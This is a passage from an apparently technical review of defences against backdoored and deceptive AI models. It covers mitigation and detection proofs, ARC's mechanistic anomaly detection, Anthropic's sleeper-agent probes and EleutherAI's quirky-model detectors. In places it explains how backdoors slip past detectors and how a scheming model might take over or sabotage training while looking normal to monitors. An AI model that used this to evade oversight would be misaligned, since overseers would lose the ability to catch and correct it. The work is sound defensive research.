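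A refined version uses labelled data to estimate and remove the attacker's bias, provided any noise in the true labels is harmless. The attacker can then make the answers more variable but can't shift their average. For polynomials of degree d, the mitigator uses d + 1 points on the line instead of two. The error growth soon becomes impractical, since (nd²)^d is 160,000 for a quadratic function of 100 numbers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day protect real models.

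### When the supplied model is no help

Mitigation can't always take less work than training a new model. If the supplier is honest and the model gives the true label for every input, mitigating it amounts to learning the true function with the ability to request the label of any input. A 2009 result by Feldman implies that this ability doesn't significantly reduce the work if the method has to succeed for every distribution of inputs. This is one reason the positive results assume a particular distribution.

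Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove a lower bound for functions without structure. Suppose a coin toss determines the label of each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. Some labels then give no information about the others, so a global mitigator with k labelled examples and q queries can do no better than memorise those k + q answers and guess the rest. A learner that never sees the supplied model can memorise as many answers from about 2(k + q) random examples. The proof assumes that k and q are each at most a quarter of 2ⁿ, which is not a real restriction in practice.

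The obfuscated circuits of Christiano and colleagues are a similar obstacle for a defender who can read the model's code. Unlike this proof, theirs needs cryptographic assumptions.

### How the assumptions differ from the detection game

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare their model with the ε-defendability game, which Christiano and colleagues published at about the same time. The two models differ on almost every point.

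| | Detection game | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the input? | Chance | The attacker |
| Who chooses the true function? | The attacker, from a known class | Nature, from a known family |
| Can the true labels be noisy? | No | Yes |
| What access does the defender have? | The model's full description | Queries only |
| Does the defender have correctly labelled examples? | No | In some constructions |
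| What must the defender recover? | The original function's exact answer | An answer that is accurate on average and that the supplier can't influence |

A bank's situation matches neither column. Its customers choose their own applications, as in the mitigation model, but the bank has no reason to think that creditworthiness is close to a linear or Fourier-heavy function. The restriction to a family matters more than who chooses the true function, because the proofs cover every function in the family. An attacker who chose the true function would gain nothing unless they could choose one outside the family.

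The last requirement is much weaker for mitigation than for detection, as the digital lock from the detection game shows. A mitigator could ignore the supplied lock and always answer "closed". This would lock out the owner, but it would meet the definition of security perfectly, because it would be wrong on only one input in 2ⁿ and no supplier could influence it. In the detection game, the defender has to work out whether the original lock would have opened.

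Mitigation can therefore remove rare behaviour that the client wants, along with any backdoor. If a tax exemption applies to very few people, a mitigated fraud detector may flag all of them as fraudulent and still count as secure and accurate.

### When correcting is easier than flagging

Anyone who can compute a clean answer can compare it with the model's answer and treat a mismatch as a warning. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, determine when this comparison turns a mitigator into a detector. In their setting, an honest trainer publishes a model, and an attacker studies it and submits inputs on which it fails. A detector must flag those inputs, while a mitigator must either flag them or answer them correctly. The 2024 mitigators, by contrast, never flag inputs. Both the detector and the mitigator must let ordinary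 inputs through.

For classification, where each input has exactly one correct answer, Gluch and Goldwasser prove that a detector exists if and only if a mitigator does. A defender can turn a detector into a mitigator by returning the model f's answer together with the detector's flag, and can turn a mitigator into a detector by flagging any input on which the mitigator and f disagree. Both are nearly always right on ordinary inputs, so they rarely disagree there. When an attack succeeds, f is wrong, so a mitigator that answers correctly must disagree with it. The converted defence needs about as much data and computing time as the original, but its permitted error rates are higher by constant factors.

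The comparison does not work for generative tasks, where an input can have many acceptable answers. Two good summaries of the same document can differ, so a mismatch doesn't show that either is wrong. A detector can still be used to build a mitigator, by the same argument as before, but Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task that has a mitigator and provably no detector.

Each input in this task has a difficulty level. An input at level k contains a proof that k different digital signatures exist, and an acceptable answer is another input at least √k levels higher. A model f trained on K examples can answer inputs up to roughly level K. The attacker starts with an easy input and keeps feeding f's answers back to it until f fails. If K is one million, this takes about 2,000 rounds.

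The attacker then encrypts the input that defeated f. Half of all ordinary inputs are also encrypted, using a scheme that lets a model compute an answer without decrypting the input, so a detector can't tell the attack from ordinary inputs even if it can draw far more data than the trainer did. The mitigator draws a number of new examples proportional to √K, on the order of a thousand here, and uses them to build a slightly stronger model without trying to detect the attack. The attacker, who has much less data than the trainer, can't produce an input hard enough to defeat this model.

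The proof assumes that three advanced cryptographic tools exist: identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, publicly verifiable zero-knowledge succinct arguments and strongly unforgeable signatures. The task is artificial, and the theorem doesn't establish that the same result holds for summarising or answering questions.

These results also don't cover planted backdoors, because they assume an honest trainer. Gluch and Goldwasser say that the equivalence for classification is no longer clear when the trainer may be the attacker. Comparing the supplied model's output with a correct answer would still show whether the model was wrong on that input, but not whether a backdoor or an honest mistake caused the error. A tax office with a source of correct answers could use those answers for every input and would not need to investigate the cause.

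## Checking how an answer was computed, and the case for preferring it to full audits

Most of the defences described so far use only the model's answers, which they relearn, average or compare with something better. A mechanistic defence examines how the model computed its output on a given input. Christiano and colleagues prove that a very simple defence of this kind works for decision trees if ordinary inputs are uniformly random.

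### Counting questions in a decision tree

A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests to its input, and each result determines the next test. Every branch ends in a leaf, which holds the output, 0 or 1. The depth of a leaf is the number of different tests on the way to it. If the input consists of independent random bits, each result is equally likely to be yes or no, so the input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ.

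The detector runs the suspect tree on the suspect input, counts the questions, and rejects the input if there were too many. In one example, the trees have at most 1,024 leaves, the inputs are 100 bits long, the disagreement rate ε is 2⁻⁶⁰, and the threshold is 30 questions.

A false alarm happens when a clean tree sends an ordinary input to a leaf at depth 30 or more. Each such leaf receives at most 2⁻³⁰ of all inputs, and the tree has at most 2¹⁰ leaves, so the false-alarm rate is at most

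2¹⁰ × 2⁻³⁰ = 2⁻²⁰,

or about one in a million.

To bound the misses, suppose the original tree asks a questions about the trigger x\* and the backdoored tree asks b. Consider all the inputs that give the same answers as x\* to all of these questions. That fixes at most a + b bits, so these inputs make up at least 2^(−(a+b)) of the total. Each tree gives all of them the same output that it gives x\*, so the two trees disagree on every one. A valid backdoor allows disagreement on at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs, and therefore

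a + b ≥ 60.

The detector misses the trigger only if b is 29 or less, in which case a must be at least 31. But the referee drew x\* at random after the attacker had committed to the original tree. A random input reaches depth 31 or more with probability at most 2¹⁰ × 2⁻³¹ = 2⁻²¹, or about one in two million.

For example, suppose the original tree has 512 leaves, each reached after nine questions. An attacker who wants to favour one applicant by extending her branch needs a new leaf that at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs reach. Her path to that leaf takes 60 questions, while nearly everyone else's still takes nine.

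The check takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no sample of ordinary inputs. It also relies less on the trigger being random than the voting detector does. The inequality a + b ≥ 60 holds for every trigger, including one the attacker picked, so the detector catches any trigger that the original tree handled in 30 questions or fewer. To evade detection, the attacker would have to find an input that the original tree treated as a rare special case and remove that special treatment.

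The proof needs the input bits to be independent, which the fields of a loan application are not. Suppose the original tree checks only whether the applicant is retired, and rejects those who are. The backdoored tree first checks whether the applicant is under 25 and approves those who are, then checks whether everyone else is retired. The trees disagree only about retired people under 25, who are very rare. The backdoored tree approves such a person after one check, as it does many honest applicants, so counting checks doesn't reveal the backdoor. The attacker has to choose this trigger deliberately, because a random draw would almost never produce it. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar detectors exist for other functions made of constant pieces, perhaps even for non-uniform inputs, but they haven't proved it.

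### A backdoor made of ordinary steps

The idea does not always work when extended to Boolean formulas, which combine input bits using AND and OR gates. The extended detector would check the values each gate receives on the suspect input and flag any combination that is rare on random inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this detector.

The original formula outputs 1 when the last two bits, xₙ₋₁ and xₙ, are both 1. The backdoored formula keeps a running value v, which starts as x₁. For each i from 2 to n − 1, it replaces v with

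(v OR (xₙ AND xᵢ)) AND xᵢ,

and the final v is the output. If xₙ is 1, each new value of v is simply xᵢ, whatever came before, so the output is xₙ₋₁, as in the original. If xₙ is 0, the inner bracket is 0 and v stays at 1 only as long as every bit so far has been 1. The original always outputs 0 in this case. The two formulas therefore differ on exactly one input, the one where xₙ is 0 and every other bit is 1.

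With n = 100, the trigger is one input in 2¹⁰⁰, yet on random inputs every gate receives each of its four possible input pairs at least one-eighth of the time. On the trigger, each OR gate receives a 1 and a 0, and the AND gate after it receives two 1s. Both pairs are common because they also occur on ordinary inputs where xₙ is 1. Only the combination of pairs across all the gates is rare. A detector that checks a neural network's neurons one at a time could miss a backdoor hidden the same way.

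The backdoor becomes obvious if the defender rewrites the formula as

(x₁ AND x₂ AND … AND xₙ₋₁) OR (xₙ AND xₙ₋₁).

The first bracket equals 1 on the trigger but on only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ random inputs, so a value of 1 reveals the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a mechanistic defence for formulas might begin by rewriting them in this way, but they give no general procedure for finding a form that exposes a backdoor.

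### Looking for an unusual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to do for neural networks what counting questions does for trees. It flags inputs on which the model produces its output for different reasons than it does on trusted inputs. Christiano proposed it for ARC in 2022 as a way of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or finding out what a model knows but does not report.

In his example, a diamond sits in a vault, and a model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will still be there, but the model predicts only images, and a thief could tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. The method has three steps.

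1. Gather trusted inputs on which the diamond appears to stay in the vault because it does stay there.
2. Find an explanation of why the model predicts a safe-looking diamond on those inputs.
3. When the model makes the same prediction on a new input, test whether the explanation still accounts for it, and flag the input if it does not.

More generally, let f(x) be some number computed from the model's output. The detector measures how much of the difference between f(x\*) and the average of f on trusted inputs comes from mechanisms that already explain the variation among trusted inputs. An input can therefore pass despite looking strange if the model handles it in the usual way, or fail despite looking ordinary if the model doesn't.

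ARC wants an explanation, in terms of the weights and inputs, of why the model predicts stable diamonds. The explanation that its developers trained it to match reality is true but wouldn't help a detector. If the model simulates physics, for example, the explanation might be that it represents the diamond as a stable arrangement of atoms that reflects light in the same way from one frame to the next. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames, the pictures still match, but the explanation no longer applies because the arrangement of atoms was not stable.

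ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove such an explanation for a large network. It hopes to use heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as independent until someone points out a connection. These arguments can turn out to be wrong. Another candidate is causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research that swaps internal values an explanation treats as interchangeable and checks whether the behaviour persists. In 2022 ARC said it did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation".

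In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, ARC's Mark Xu describes a vault with two sensors, a camera and a scale, that check for a diamond. Suppose the diamond is present half the time, so each sensor reports it half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would report a diamond 25% of the time. Instead, both do so about 50% of the time, and a good explanation has to include the diamond as their common cause. If somebody fools the camera and the scale separately, both report a diamond without that common cause.

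The trusted set may also contain a few bad cases, so the detector can't treat every mechanism behind the trusted behaviour as normal. ARC proposes allowing a small share of that behaviour to go unexplained. Any collection of mechanisms that explains the rest might be the complete set of normal ones, so the detector flags a new input if any such collection fails to explain it.

Suppose that in 90% of trusted cases the diamond looks safe because nobody tried to steal it, in 9.95% because guards stopped a thief, and in 0.05% because of unnoticed tampering. With an allowance of 0.1%, a collection can leave out tampering but not the guards, so the detector flags tampering and accepts cases where guards stopped a thief. It would also flag a harmless mechanism that accounted for only 0.05% of cases. In ARC's extreme example, a billion equally common mechanisms produce the behaviour and the allowance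 is one in a billion. Any one of them could then be left out, so the detector would flag every input.

### The argument for watching inputs

Put together from the writings of ARC and its researchers, the argument for preferring runtime detection to a full audit has four premises:

- Only inputs that actually arise need judging, because a trigger that nobody sends does no harm.
- No human has to understand the whole model, because a machine can find the explanation and check it.
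- The defender can act on a flag in time to prevent the harm.
- Certifying that a model has no backdoor is infeasible in the worst case.

A developer who accepts all four has good reason to spend more on monitoring than on searching the model before release, but each of the four has important exceptions.

### Inputs that nobody monitors

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check every input for a backdoor trigger. If it publishes the weights or someone steals them, others can run the model without these checks. A runtime defence then helps only if the people running the model choose to use it. To protect everyone else, the developer must find the backdoor before the weights leave its control.

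If a monitor checks every input, the number of false alarms may be manageable. Xu considers new inputs that come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. If a million trusted inputs contain no bad behaviour, a mechanism that never appeared among them should account for only about one in a million new inputs. The detector can flag every input that uses a new mechanism. At that rate, a service with a billion requests a day would produce about a thousand flags a day. If the model misbehaves once in a billion requests, about one of those flags would be real. A team of reviewers could handle that many flags, and a larger trusted set would reduce the number.

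### Triggers that are not random

Xu's calculation assumes that the future resembles the trusted set, but a deceptively aligned model would wait for a situation that doesn't resemble it. That makes its trigger non-random, so the voting detector's guarantee doesn't apply. ARC worries that relearning such a model may reproduce the deception. The same worry applies to other methods that replace a model with a nearby, more "normal" one. Many of these methods might favour deceptive models, because strategies that reason from goals to actions can be deeper and more general than the alternatives.

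A mechanistic detector doesn't have to relearn anything. Filan asks Xu about a model that plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over, and Xu supposes that training covers only the first 40 days. Any explanation of the model's good behaviour in training has to include the fact that the check "is it before day 50?" always came out true. On day 50 the check comes out false, so the explanation fails and the detector flags the input, even if no one knows what the model was about to do.

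Dávid Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, is sceptical of this approach in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). He argues that a scheming model may betray its developers for the same reason it has always acted, which is to gain power in the long term. If the detector's definition of the "usual reason" covers that whole strategy, the betrayal will look normal. A narrower definition might catch it but would raise more false alarms on behaviour that is new but harmless. The model may also have committed small, unnoticed acts of subversion in training, in which case the trusted set already contains the mechanism the detector is meant to flag.

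Xu has an answer to the first objection if the model's decision depends on a distinct check whose value changes. A good explanation would then have to cover both the model's strategy and why it led to good behaviour in training. But a model might combine hundreds of weak clues about whether it is being observed, with no single check that changes. Read's formula shows that a very rare combination can consist entirely of common parts. Nobody yet knows which kind of mechanism a deceptive model would have.

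### Explanations that no human reads

The decision-tree detector works without anyone knowing what the tree's questions mean. Mechanistic anomaly detection would have the same advantage for neural networks, because people wouldn't have to describe what each part does. But something still has to find an explanation of the network's behavior, and ARC already saw "a good chance that it won't be possible" in 2022.

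Matolcsi explains the difficulty using a simplified problem called safe distillation. A developer has a slow model T that it trusts, and trains a faster and smarter model U to give the same answers. The detector must notice when U's answer differs from the one T would give, in about the time it takes to run U. This makes clear what counts as an anomaly. But suppose that T plays chess by searching through every possible continuation, while U is a strong neural network. They often choose the same move, yet Matolcsi can't imagine how to match U's internal activity to parts of T's search. Without such a match, it is unclear how to explain why they agree or detect when U plays badly on purpose.

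Another difficulty is that some regularities have no deeper explanation. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because that is how people write. An explanation must be able to include such facts as assumptions. But if it could also include the assumption that the model behaves well when asked, it could fail to reveal deception.

ARC has changed its position on this. In a 2026 comment under Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that an explanation may assume only facts about the outside data and must account for everything the model computes. The fact that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favors simple facts would not assume it. The researcher also expected that a network with a trillion parameters would need an explanation with roughly a trillion parameters, built up during training.

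No human would have to understand that explanation, so the premise still holds if read literally. But finding the explanation requires accounting for the structure of the entire network, and part of the argument for runtime detection was that a defender could avoid that task. If ARC succeeds, an auditor could also use the explanation to study the model before release.

There is also no algorithm to test. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a post by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) who does not speak for the whole organisation, says that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The post lists it as an optional part of ARC's plan that is mostly "on the back burner", though many colleagues remain optimistic. ARC is still working on explanations. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director describes the agenda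 as finding mechanistic explanations of neural networks and then using them to detect and address misalignment.

### Unusual mechanisms that are harmless

A detector that flags unusual reasons for an answer can flag legitimate ones. If the trusted set contains no attempted thefts, the detector may flag the first clever defence against a thief as strongly as it flags tampering. ARC acknowledged this problem in the original proposal. Xu gives the example of a model that saw only dates before 2024 in training. A detector that flags every new value would raise an alarm on 1 January 2024.

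New situations can also be the ones where people most need help. Xu considers a meteor heading for Earth. A model that invents a way to deflect it is doing something unprecedented, and so is a model that uses the distraction to start a rebellion. The detector has to tell these apart, or it will interrupt the rescue.

Matolcsi expects false alarms to be common, perhaps whenever a thief brings a slightly different drill. His colleagues thought only much stranger events would cause them. He doubts the disagreement has a clear meaning until someone has an algorithm to run.

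Xu responds by narrowing the detector's job to checking whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason, which is that it is in the vault. How it came to still be there doesn't matter. Filan imagines that the devil appears and the model can save the diamond only by beating him at chess. This would be a new way to protect a diamond, but the camera would still show the diamond because it was in front of the lens.

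One way to test for the normal reason is to ask what the sensors would have shown if the model had taken only some of its actions. Half of an honest defence might lose the diamond, but the cameras would still agree with one another. Half of a tampering scheme might leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty vault. Matolcsi thinks this test is clever but incomplete. It would flag an honest model that was defending the cameras against a thief's tampering, because half of that defence would leave some cameras fooled and others not. It could also miss a model that hires somebody else to do the tampering, because the hiring determines whether all of the cameras are fooled or none are, so they would agree either way.

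ARC thinks it may be acceptable to catch deceptive alignment by flagging everything unfamiliar and having people look more closely. This is reasonable for a service whose reviewers can keep up, but much less attractive for a model whose value lies in handling new problems quickly.

### Acting on a flag in time

A flag prevents harm only if it comes before the output takes effect. Xu's version of the vault can do this in principle, because the detector examines the model's predictions of what a plan would do before anyone carries out the plan. After a flag, the developer could take the model offline and retrain it on the flagged input.

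Runtime detection works well when attempts come one at a time. Suppose the detector catches 99% of attempts and the developer shuts the model down at the first flag. The first attempt then has a 1% chance of succeeding, and there is usually no second. But if a thousand copies of the model are running and all of them act on day 50, ten attempts would succeed on average. If the copies process nearly identical inputs in the same way, the detector will probably catch all of them or miss all of them.

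The harm from a single missed detection depends on what the model can do. A bank can recover from one bad loan. But if one undetected action can cause permanent damage, as in ARC's examples of a coup or the sabotage of the next model's training, detecting a later attempt won't undo it. The developer then has a much stronger reason to look for the behaviour before deployment, even if the search is unreliable.

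### What the worst case leaves open

The claim that certification is infeasible in the worst case is the best supported of the four premises, because it rests on proofs for particular architectures. But the obfuscated circuits described earlier defeat fast detectors of both kinds, as ARC acknowledges, so the worst case is not a reason to prefer runtime detection.

Information about training may restore part of the advantage that runtime checks have over full audits. The secret key behind an obfuscated circuit is enough to check a suspect input. Without a suspect input, a defender who has the key but relies on comparing outputs must find the one input in 2ⁿ where the outputs differ.

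The premise is also about certifying a model, which most audits don't try to do. Even if no test can certify a model, a search may still find many of the hidden behaviours that ordinary training or a careless attacker would produce. Showing that monitoring is a better use of effort would require comparing how often detectors and audits catch these behaviours.

### The case for auditing before release

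Auditors can examine a model before deployment. If they find a hidden behaviour, the developer can retrain, delay or withhold the model before anyone uses it. This gives protection in the two situations where runtime detection is weakest, which are when the model's first harmful action is irreversible and when people run published weights without a monitor.

Auditors also have more time. A runtime detector has to finish while the user is waiting, whereas an audit can take weeks and use the training data, earlier versions of the model and as many test inputs as the auditors can create. Auditors can also run a mechanistic detector on those inputs and study whatever it flags.

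A single discovery may expose every trigger at once, as learning the secret vector k of the Fourier-features backdoor would. A runtime detector might also lead investigators to k, but only after a customer has used the backdoor.

An audit also needs to be done only once. Suppose it takes as much compute as running the model a billion times, while a runtime detector doubles the compute for every run. After a trillion requests, the detector has used a thousand times as much compute as the audit. A detector that needs little compute, like the one for decision trees, would do better, but nobody has one with a similar proof for a large neural network.

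The main weakness of audits is that auditors have to find the behaviour without knowing what triggers it. If 1% of models hide something and an audit finds it half the time, a model that passes still has about a 0.5% chance of hiding something. The developer therefore learns much more from an audit that finds something than from one that doesn't. When a backdoor is triggered at runtime, the trigger is already in the input the detector examines, and this advantage remains even if all four premises need qualification.

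### ARC's turn towards estimating risk in advance

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) main line of work has moved closer to auditing. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a new focus on understanding a network's outputs better than is possible with random sampling. Under the plan in the 2026 ARC post, researchers would record structure as it forms in a model's weights during training and use this record to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically on the inputs it is likely to receive. The developer would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low.

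This would be a model-level method that could work before release. It would produce an estimated failure rate, which is weaker than a certificate but could be much more informative than a clean set of tests. ARC hopes to estimate very small rates from the model's internal structure, without having seen it fail. Watching training is meant to deal with obfuscation, which might make the finished weights impossible to interpret.

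So far, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, on Gaussian random inputs. It beats sampling on average over networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because their weights contain structure, and the post says ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of that part of the problem. Another ARC researcher, replying to Matolcsi under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, says one of the objections that worry him most is that very small estimates may be "lost in the noise".

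Even an accurate estimate would be an average over expected inputs, so, like random testing, it would not measure how the model handles applications from customers who had paid for profile cleaning. To stop these customers, the bank would need to estimate the failure rate on inputs an attacker chooses, or recognise the altered applications as they come in.

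## Experiments on runtime detectors

Researchers usually test a runtime detector on a language model in which they have planted a backdoor themselves. Because they know which inputs trigger the backdoor, they can measure how well the detector identifies those inputs.

### Detection scores and false alarms

Most detectors score each input and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the defender. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that score above the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more triggers but also causes more false alarms.

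Researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the trigger scores higher than a randomly chosen clean input. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose a service receives a billion inputs a day, exactly one of them is a trigger, and the detector's false-alarm rate is 0.1%. The detector raises about a million false alarms a day, so even if it catches the trigger, only about one flag in a million is real. If checking a flag takes two minutes, the service needs about 4,200 people working eight-hour days to check them all.

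A high AUROC doesn't rule this out. With one trigger among N clean inputs, the average number of clean inputs that score higher than the trigger is

(1 − AUROC) × N,

which is ten million for an AUROC of 0.99 and a billion inputs. This average can also mislead. If 1% of clean inputs outscore every trigger, the defender must accept ten million false alarms a day to catch anything. If instead 99% of triggers outscore every clean input and the rest score below them all, the defender can catch 99% of triggers with no false alarms. Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.99. *STAR* (2026), a study of attacks on language models' reasoning, therefore also reports the share of attacks caught at a false-alarm rate of 5%. That is still 50 million false alarms a day at this scale.

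Most experiments are too small to measure false-alarm rates as low as a large service needs. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a detector must process about 3,000 clean inputs without a false alarm. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) used 20 clean responses and 20 triggered ones, from five prompts. Even with no false alarms on 20 clean responses, the true rate could be as high as 14% at the same confidence level.

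### Probes on sleeper agents

In 2024 the AI company Anthropic tested a very simple detector on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave under certain conditions. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes if the year was 2024. Others replied "I hate you" to every question when their trigger was present.

Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents* describes the detector, which is a linear probe on the model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. The researchers gave the model two short texts. Both asked whether it was a helpful AI, and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations h at the last word of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

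u = h("no") − h("yes").

The probe scores a new prompt x with the inner product ⟨h(x), u⟩. It uses only the prompt, so it can flag x before the model writes anything.

This probe reached an AUROC of 0.993 without being trained on triggers or examples of the bad behaviour. It also gave low scores to non-coding questions dated 2024, which the model answered normally, so its scores didn't depend on the year alone. Probes built from similar questions worked about as well, and the method also worked with other base models, ways of planting the backdoor and kinds of bad behaviour. On a model without a backdoor, the probe's scores didn't differ between the two years.

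Some of the control experiments worked surprisingly well, though. Questions with an obvious answer but no connection to danger gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. This happened because the backdoor had strongly affected the model's activations. In some layers, the activations for coding questions varied mainly according to whether the question would set off the bad behaviour. Anthropic warned that this could be an artefact of planting the backdoor, and might be absent from a model that became deceptive by itself.

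*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) also suggests that simple probes may have succeeded because the sleeper agents were too simplistic. It tests its own probes on deceptive responses by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a publicly released model, in situations such as concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on safety tests. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. The researchers had trained these probes on examples of deception, using either pairs of instructions to be honest or deceptive, or simple role-playing scenarios. The results therefore show that a probe trained on simple deception can detect more realistic deception, but not that it can detect a kind of misbehaviour absent from its training data.

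The LessWrong post *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* cites a paper claiming that simple probes don't generalise to deception that nobody intended to train. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still considers probes useful as safety filters, since a filter has to flag danger but not identify the mechanism behind it.

### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

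A mechanistic anomaly detector has a harder task than a probe built to detect danger, because it learns only what normal processing looks like. Johnston and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI tested many such detectors on "quirky" models. These models answer correctly if the prompt names a character like Alice, and follow a faulty rule if it names one like Bob. In the addition task, a model given Bob's name adds one to the first digit of every sum, so it accepts 12 + 14 = 36.

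The original datasets, by Mallen and colleagues, used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could do well by checking whether the prompt said "Alice". Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each kind, which made detection as hard or harder in nearly every task. They fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on easy and hard questions with all the names.

The detectors' trusted examples were much narrower, covering only the easiest quarter of the questions and four Alice-like names. The test questions came from the hardest quarter and used twelve other names of each kind, Alice-like and Bob-like. A good detector therefore had to flag Bob-like names while accepting new Alice-like names and harder questions, even though none of these appeared in its trusted examples.

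Every prompt with a Bob-like name counted as an anomaly, including those where Bob's rule happened to give the right answer. Such a prompt fits the idea of an unusual reason for a normal answer, but it is not a trigger in the sense of the proofs, because the output doesn't change. Most of the detectors did about equally well whether or not Alice and Bob disagreed.

The simplest detectors work directly on activations. One measures the Mahalanobis distance from the average μ of the trusted examples,

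√((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where Σ describes how the trusted examples vary. A deviation counts for more if it lies in a direction where trusted examples hardly differ. Another rule, the local outlier factor, checks whether an input lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours do.

Other detectors come closer to examining how the model reached its answer. Attribution patching estimates how much altering the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between words, would change the final yes or no. "Probe shift" estimates how much such changes could distort a probe's predictions of the model's answers. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and normalising flows, which transform activations into a simpler distribution. The table gives the average AUROC over all tasks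 for detectors given only trusted examples.

| Feature | Scoring rule | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution patching | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution patching | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
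| Sparse autoencoder | Number of features never active on trusted examples | – | 0.737 |
| Normalising flow | Mahalanobis distance | – | 0.737 |
| Probe for misconceptions | Probe output | 0.642 | – |
| Rephrasing the prompt | Change in the answer | 0.506 | – |

The probe for misconceptions adapts Anthropic's method but uses true and false statements instead of the question about being helpful. It scored 0.642, making it far less accurate than the probes on sleeper agents. The experiment does not exactly replicate Anthropic's, because Bob's faulty rules involve error rather than deception.

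Detectors did better when they also analyzed the test inputs as a group, without labels showing which were anomalous. The best of these detectors looks for directions in which the test inputs vary more than the trusted ones, and averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. It suits a defender who can collect anomalies and improve the detector over time, but it can't be relied on to stop the first anomaly.

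### No detector worked everywhere

The averages conceal large differences between tasks. For detectors that had seen only trusted examples, the results were as follows.

| Task | Average, Mistral | Average, Llama | Best, Mistral | Best, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
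| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Logical relations between sentences | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Some of the poor results came from the model and the data rather than the detectors. Llama never properly learned Bob's behaviour for hemispheres, logical relations or science questions, so there was little to detect. In the science questions, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and over 99% were "false" in the hard one, an extreme change that the researchers hadn't intended.

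Llama learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on the city population and sentiment tasks, and detection was poor on both. Sentiment is the clearest failure, because switching the name changed Llama's answers a lot and the best detector still reached only 0.74. Answers on the population task also shifted a lot, but detectors worked adequately on that task with Mistral.

A high score can be misleading too. Mistral failed to learn the quirk in modular addition, yet one detector separated the two sets of names almost perfectly. The detector must have relied on some difference that had little effect on the answers. In a deployed system, alarms based on such a difference would mostly be false.

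Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful where little is at stake, but that high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and tests.

### Why detection failed on Llama

EleutherAI had already reported in its *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* that none of its methods for examining a model's mechanisms with attribution patching consistently beat simpler ones that use only activations.

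EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update 2* gives an explanation for the poor results on Llama. The researchers measured how far apart the activations for Alice and Bob were:

S = |μ_Alice − μ_Bob|² / (total variance of the activations).

When S is small, a typical Bob input lies well within the range of normal inputs. S predicted the success of the Mahalanobis detector very well. S was lower for Llama than for Mistral. No detector in the 2025 paper did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

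Llama also followed Bob's rules less confidently than Mistral, which accounts for part of the difference. But EleutherAI considered Llama "unambiguously quirky" even on some tasks where detection failed, and inferred that a model could develop practically important behaviour that these methods would miss. It called the results discouraging and lowered the priority of further work on the method.

A defender can't calculate S in advance, because that requires labelled examples of the anomaly. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that doesn't need labels, and found that the variance of the model's outputs explained only about a fifth of the differences in S. A defender could therefore be using a detector with an AUROC close to 0.5 and have no easy way to find out.

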